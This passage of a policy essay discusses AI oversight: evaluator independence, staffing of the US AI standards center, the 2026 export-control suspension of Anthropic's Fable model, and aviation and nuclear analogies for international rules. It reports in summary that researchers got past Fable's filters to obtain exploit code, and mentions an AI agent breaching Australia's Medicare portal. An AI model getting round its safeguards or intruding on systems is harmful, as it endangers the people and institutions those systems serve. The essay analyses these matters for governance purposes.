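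Ratings would be the hardest part of Gujarat's system to copy, because a second measurement there could expose a false one. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators partly on the rigour of their public reasoning. But a well-reasoned report can still be wrong, and nobody will find out if the model's dangerous ability stays hidden. A regulator could instead plant weaknesses in some models and see which evaluators find them.

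Some officials worry instead that evaluators will be too hostile. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the administration distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Random assignment would also stop an official from picking a hostile evaluator for a company he disliked, but it will not correct for an outlook that most qualified evaluators share.

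Capture can also come from unequal access to the regulator. In August the administration completed the voluntary testing framework required by Trump's June order and kept it secret. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers got to see it but open-source developers were largely left out. A large company can design its next model to pass a review that its smaller rivals cannot read about.

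### Hiring enough experts

A government agency could avoid some of these conflicts by running the tests itself, and Anthropic suggests that government evaluators could eventually replace the private ones. The American agency is far from able to do this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed to include "super intelligence", gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press. If each expert costs $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the whole budget would pay for 25 people to cover biology, cybersecurity and loss of control at all the major developers.

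Testing AI agents also takes more work than testing chatbots. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that testers used to check only whether an agent had, for example, booked the right flight, but now have to check every step it took for serious mistakes.

Money is the easier problem to solve. A 0.1 percent fee on a developer's $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million, five times the center's budget. Congress already lets bank regulators pay more than the standard federal scale, which ends at just under $200,000. Neither measure would let an agency match what the largest AI companies pay, but the agency only needs enough people who can tell when a developer's explanation is incomplete.

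Experts without ties to the industry are harder to find, because few people have studied frontier models closely without working for a company that makes them. In April the center hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as its director. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but the administration pushed him out after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his links to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. His replacement resigned within months, and in November the center still had no permanent head.

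A regulator should require its staff to sell their shares in AI developers and to wait before taking a job with a company they inspected. If it also rejects everyone who has worked for a developer, it will have few qualified inspectors to choose from. Long waiting periods also make hiring harder, since a young researcher may not want to give up two years of industry work after leaving the regulator.

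Independence from the industry also does little good if the agency depends on politicians. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the center more influence and money, while others feared the White House would alter or suppress its findings. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would reduce that risk.

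### How Claude Fable disappeared and came back

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with filters to block dangerous requests. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

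Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the filters. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of this, and officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic, however, said the officials gave no details and asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

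At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models.

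Anthropic's engineers spent the next two weeks working with officials. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

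The administration gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that a letter of this kind did not need other departments' approval, S&P Global (2026) reported.

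Anthropic disputes that the danger was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it names, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but another tester could check it. The government could have settled much of the argument by publishing its evaluation.

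Lawyers also questioned whether the government had the power to issue the order. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as outside these controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, whereas his order covered foreign nationals from every country. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

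### Informal power and a formal grounding

The Cato Institute argued that this informal system was even worse than drug-style approval, which at least comes with a statute, published reasons and a right of appeal. Nobody outside the talks knew what had made Fable too dangerous to sell or what would make it safe enough, and no company could have predicted that the government would use export controls. Cato concluded that the voluntary system was a licensing system in disguise, in which companies that refused to take part could expect retaliation.

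Kessler's testimony supports that last point. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, makes much the same case as Cato, but from the left. It warns that a president could secretly give his own party early access to a model before an election.

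Cato is too generous to formal regulators when it says their procedures guarantee due process, and it acknowledges itself that the drug regulator can also act for political reasons. The informal system did have one advantage, speed. The government acted within days of Fable's release and reversed itself in less than three weeks. If the danger had been as serious as Sacks said, a long public consultation would have been reckless.

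But the FAA can act just as quickly in public, as a comparison with the 737 MAX shows.

| | 737 MAX grounding, 2019 | Fable and Mythos order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Public emergency order | Private letter, which Bloomberg published four days later |
| Stated grounds | Similarities between the two crashes | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Who had to comply | All US airlines flying the type, and foreign ones in US airspace | One company |
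| Conditions for return | Published in draft for comment, then as a binding directive | Agreed in private talks |
| Time until return | 20 months | 19 days for Fable |
| Challenge in court | Direct petition to a federal appeals court | Most ordinary grounds for review excluded by export-control law |

Politics also played a part in the FAA's decision. Boeing's chief executive called Trump to argue that the MAX was safe, and the United States grounded it later than most other countries did. But because the FAA published its reasons, pilots, foreign regulators and victims' families could challenge them and comment on the repairs before the aircraft returned to service.

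The grounding also applied to every airline that flew the MAX, regardless of its relations with the White House. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's model. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but the suspicion would have been much easier to dismiss if the rule had covered every model with the same ability.

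An AI agency could not spend 20 months on a model that will be obsolete in a year. It could still publish a short statement of its reasons on the day it issues an order, withhold only the details that would help attackers, and let a court review the order within weeks.

### Precise rules or broad principles

Congress could also limit an agency's power by writing precise rules, such as a ban on releasing any model that scores above a certain level on a weapons test. A company can tell in advance whether it complies with such a rule, and an official cannot easily bend it. A broad principle, such as a duty to keep catastrophic risks acceptably low, covers dangers nobody foresaw, but someone has to decide what it means in each case.

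Precise rules and broad principles are both harder to use when the regulator knows less than the company. Officials who write precise rules for something they do not understand may measure the wrong thing, and developers will learn to pass the test without making their models safer. If officials rely on a principle, the developer can use its better knowledge to decide how to comply, but it can also interpret the principle in its own favour. Vague wording also gives a hostile official more room to punish a company.

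Applying precise targets still requires judgement. The FAA set exact failure-rate targets, but which target applied to MCAS depended on Boeing's view that pilots would handle a malfunction.

Like *Certified Safe*, *From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles and making them more specific over time. It also says that regulators should closely supervise how developers follow the principles, and that governments urgently need to build up expertise. The plan depends on that expertise, because an agency with 25 experts would often have to accept the developers' interpretation of a principle.

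The rules on when the government may act can be precise much sooner. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls on encryption have long used published thresholds, such as key length, so a company could work out whether the controls applied to it even though the government kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy suggests publishing similar thresholds for AI models, including the cyber abilities that would trigger a review.

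After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It has four criteria: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. With an agreed scale, the argument in June would have been largely about whether weaker models could do the same things as Fable, and government testers could have checked that in days. But Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell AI models. A regulator that adopted it would need its own experts to decide whether the companies had set the threshold for a severe case too high.

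## Whether the rules could hold across borders

Even a competent and fair American agency could not inspect a developer in Shanghai. Aviation faced a similar problem in the 1940s, when long-range aircraft could reach countries that had no say in how the aircraft were built or who flew them. Governments solved it without a world regulator. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline, yet airlines from rival states fly to each other's countries under largely the same safety rules.

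### The Chicago Convention

Delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to write the rules for peacetime flying. The United States led the world in aircraft production and wanted airlines to fly wherever they liked. Britain feared an American monopoly and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. According to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, the delegates never settled this dispute and left landing rights to deals between pairs of countries. Meanwhile, the technical subcommittees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences.

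The treaty's text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953), starts from the principle that each state controls the airspace above its territory. No scheduled international flight may enter without that state's permission. The treaty also created ICAO and a procedure for setting standards:

1. ICAO's Council, which the member states elect, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote.
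2. The standard takes effect within three months, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all member states object. With 193 members, that would take 97 objections.
3. A state that cannot or will not comply must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. When ICAO amends a standard, the state has 60 days to do this.
4. ICAO passes the information on to every other state.

A state can opt out of almost any standard, but it must disclose this. Other states must recognise its airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. If an aircraft fell short of a standard when it was certified, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft needs permission from each foreign country it enters. Inspectors there can check its papers when it lands.

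Recognition does not require a country to approve a foreign design for its own airlines. China certified the C919, its competitor to the Boeing 737, in 2022, but the European regulator insisted on its own review and said in 2025 that the review would take another three to six years.

### Permission to land

ICAO has audited its members since 1999 to check whether each has adequate laws, inspectors and licensing. The United States also makes its own assessments. When a foreign airline applies to fly there, the Transportation Department asks the FAA whether the airline's home regulator can oversee it properly. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the agency judges the country, not the individual airline. Countries that meet ICAO's standards are rated Category 1, and those that do not are rated Category 2.

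Costa Rica lost its Category 1 rating in 2019 after holding it since 1996. Its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023 and changed its aviation law before the FAA restored its rating. The penalty applies to every airline in the country, so even the best-run airlines have a reason to press their government for a stronger regulator.

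This pressure works only on countries that still have access they could lose. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments closed their airspace to Russian airlines, and Russia put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register so that its airlines could keep flying them. The FAA moved Russia to Category 2 that April, but Russian airlines had already lost their American routes.

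Compliance is also uneven among countries that remain in the system. In October 2026 ICAO called states' enforcement of the rules for flying and manoeuvring aircraft "inconsistent" (CAPA, *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*, 2026). ICAO's legal director, Michal Gill, said that disputes over closed airspace and aircraft shot down were taking more and more time from work on common standards (CAPA, *ICAO director of legal affairs*, 2026).

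### What AI has instead of landing rights

Governments control several things that AI developers want, most obviously access to customers. The EU can already ask a developer to withdraw a model from its market, wherever the developer is based. A company that earns a third of its revenue in Europe will probably comply, but one that earns 1 percent in a small country might leave. A developer shut out of Western markets could also sell elsewhere. In July, China announced AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026).

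Governments that wanted to recognise each other's approvals would first need comparable rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that some countries ban certain AI practices while others allow them under conditions, so an agreement written for one kind of law would fit the other badly. Countries also differ in whether their incident-reporting rules specify who receives a report, what triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens to a company that does not send it.

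Advanced chips are another source of leverage, because few companies can make them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests building verification into chips and giving manufacturers wider access to foreign markets in return. It describes adoption as a bigger obstacle than the technology, since the leading AI countries would have to accept such chips themselves. Using this leverage may also weaken it, if countries respond by making their own chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, as it tried to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

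Access to cloud computing is more like permission to land, because the cloud company can withdraw it at any time, whereas a government loses most of its control over a chip once it has been sold. To enforce the rules, the company would need to know who the customer was and roughly what the customer was computing. Insurance could help too, if hospitals and banks could get cover only for AI systems that met an international standard. But this would not affect armies or intelligence agencies, which do not need an insurer's approval.

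### Where the parallel breaks

Every aircraft has the nationality of the one state that registers it, and that state is responsible for its certificate. An AI model, by contrast, might be trained in California, run in a data centre in Ireland and have users in Kenya. If its developer publishes the weights, copies may soon exist in every country, and anyone who has one can run it without asking permission.

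The Chicago Convention also leaves domestic flying largely to each state, which is tolerable because an unsafe aircraft that flies only within one country mostly endangers people there. But an AI agent can cause harm abroad while running on computers in its home country. OpenAI's agent breached Australia's Medicare portal without any Australian official having let it into the country. An AI treaty would therefore have to cover what companies do inside their own countries, and governments are much more protective of their control over that than over their airports.

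The hardest problem is military power. The Convention excludes military, customs and police aircraft and leaves states free to act as they choose in a war or a declared national emergency. The exclusion works because a fighter and an airliner are different machines, whereas the same AI model can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank or for a foreign army. A treaty that exempted military AI would let a government exempt almost any frontier model by giving it to the armed forces. If the treaty covered military AI, governments would have to open some of their most secret work to inspection.

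### Counting uranium and counting chips

Nuclear inspectors do enter sites that matter to national security. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks it with measurements, seals and cameras. For each site, inspectors calculate:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

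If a plant began the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 200 and shipped 180, it should end the year with 520. If inspectors found 517, three kilograms would be unaccounted for. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. This accounting is less reliable at large plants, because a 1 percent measurement error at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

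The calculation depends on stolen plutonium being missing from where it was kept. Someone who steals an AI model by copying it leaves the original in place, so the same calculation would not detect the theft.

Chips can be counted, however. An H200 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a developer used 40 percent of that capacity for 90 days, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need:

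10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips

Inspectors could find a data centre of that size from its electricity use alone, but they would need access to learn what it was computing. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, about 900 chips would be enough two years later, and a small company could hide those in an ordinary building. Running a finished model can take as few as eight chips. Regroup Playbook describes nuclear-style verification as nearly impossible for AI, which is right for copies of models but too pessimistic for the largest training runs.

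Inspectors would also need each country's permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the IAEA works by consent, cannot enforce its findings alone and took decades to build. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

### An ICAO for AI

Regroup Playbook argued in November 2026 for copying the 1944 aviation bargain. All countries would agree on technical safety rules and a common way of classifying incidents, while smaller groups negotiated over export controls and access to computing power. Countries would therefore not have to settle their commercial rivalry before agreeing on safety. As in aviation, companies could report honest mistakes without fear that the reports would be used against them in court.

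In aviation, countries such as the United States grant landing rights only to airlines from countries with adequate safety oversight, which gives governments a commercial reason to maintain that oversight. The US government, however, withholds advanced chips from China to preserve its own lead. A Chinese developer that passed every safety test would still not get the chips, so the restriction gives it no reason to take the tests. Export controls could encourage compliance only if Washington were willing to relax them in return.

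Governments have not agreed on what such a body would do. At the UN General Assembly in September, Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting, Britain proposed global principles, and Türkiye proposed a UN convention. In a declaration led by Finland and Norway, more than 30 countries asked whether a new institution was needed.

Alan Tan, an aviation law professor at the National University of Singapore, told The Straits Times that any global agreement would fail without the United States and China. He proposed that the two negotiate first, as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear arms, and bring in other countries later through a UN treaty and agency. ICAO's history is more encouraging, because it operated without the Soviet Union, which stayed away from the Chicago conference and did not join until 1970. But Soviet aircraft mainly endangered people in Soviet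 airspace, while an AI body without China would leave out developers whose models people can download anywhere.

Singapore hopes to serve as a neutral tester of AI systems. It introduced AI Verify, a toolkit for auditing them, in 2022 and designated a national AI safety institute in 2024. Dennis Yap, who runs a Singaporean AI start-up, says the country has credibility with both Washington and Beijing and could be where "the world goes to get AI checked".

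Singapore's neutrality would make its test results easier to believe, but the United States and China would still be unlikely to share what the most useful tests require. These tests need a model with its safeguards removed, and some need classified knowledge of weapons. Singapore could more easily test models already on sale, or design tests for American and Chinese laboratories to run at home on the same open model. If their results matched, each side would have more reason to trust the other's reports on models it could not examine.

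### Would rules hand the lead to China?

Trump's main objection to slowing down is that China would not. On 20 November he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," using the initials of his preferred term, "super intelligence", according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. This is a serious objection to a long halt, which could outlast the American lead.

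This argument is much weaker against a short review. Trump himself has put the lead at a year or more, and a 30-day review would use up at most a twelfth of that. The armed forces could also use a model before its public release.

Supporters of shared rules reply that if both countries required the same review, neither would fall behind and both would be safer. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks, but a criminal does not need the world's best model to attack a hospital. Chinese safeguards would help prevent such attacks, so the United States has a direct interest in China having good rules.

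Whether the rules could hold across borders depends on whether each country can check that the other complies. An airline cannot land its planes in secret, but a government could announce a strict review of AI systems and quietly exempt its most important laboratory. Shared rules on public releases would be the easiest to check, because each country can test what the other's companies sell. Limits on training would require inspections of data centres, and limits on military use would be even harder to verify.

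### What the United States and China have put in writing

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced in a written summary a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). China confirmed the channel in its own statement. The White House summary did not include a starting date, a definition of an incident or details of what information the two sides would share, according to the Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026). On the day Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States would not slow down and that he was "not looking to open it up", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set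 up AI safety channel* reported.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Three days later the leaders met again in Shenzhen. In China's account, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work.

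An earlier promise was narrower but firmer. In November 2024 the White House said that Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's official summary echoed this, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024).

None of the published texts commits either country to a safety standard, a test or an inspection. The incident channel is still a sensible place to start, because it requires less trust than any of those. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the hospital might well notice the attack but mistake it for a deliberate one by the US government. A prompt warning from Washington, with enough technical detail for Chinese engineers to check, could prevent retaliation without revealing how the model works. The two governments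 would first have to agree on which incidents require a call and how quickly, and require their own developers to report incidents early enough to meet that deadline.
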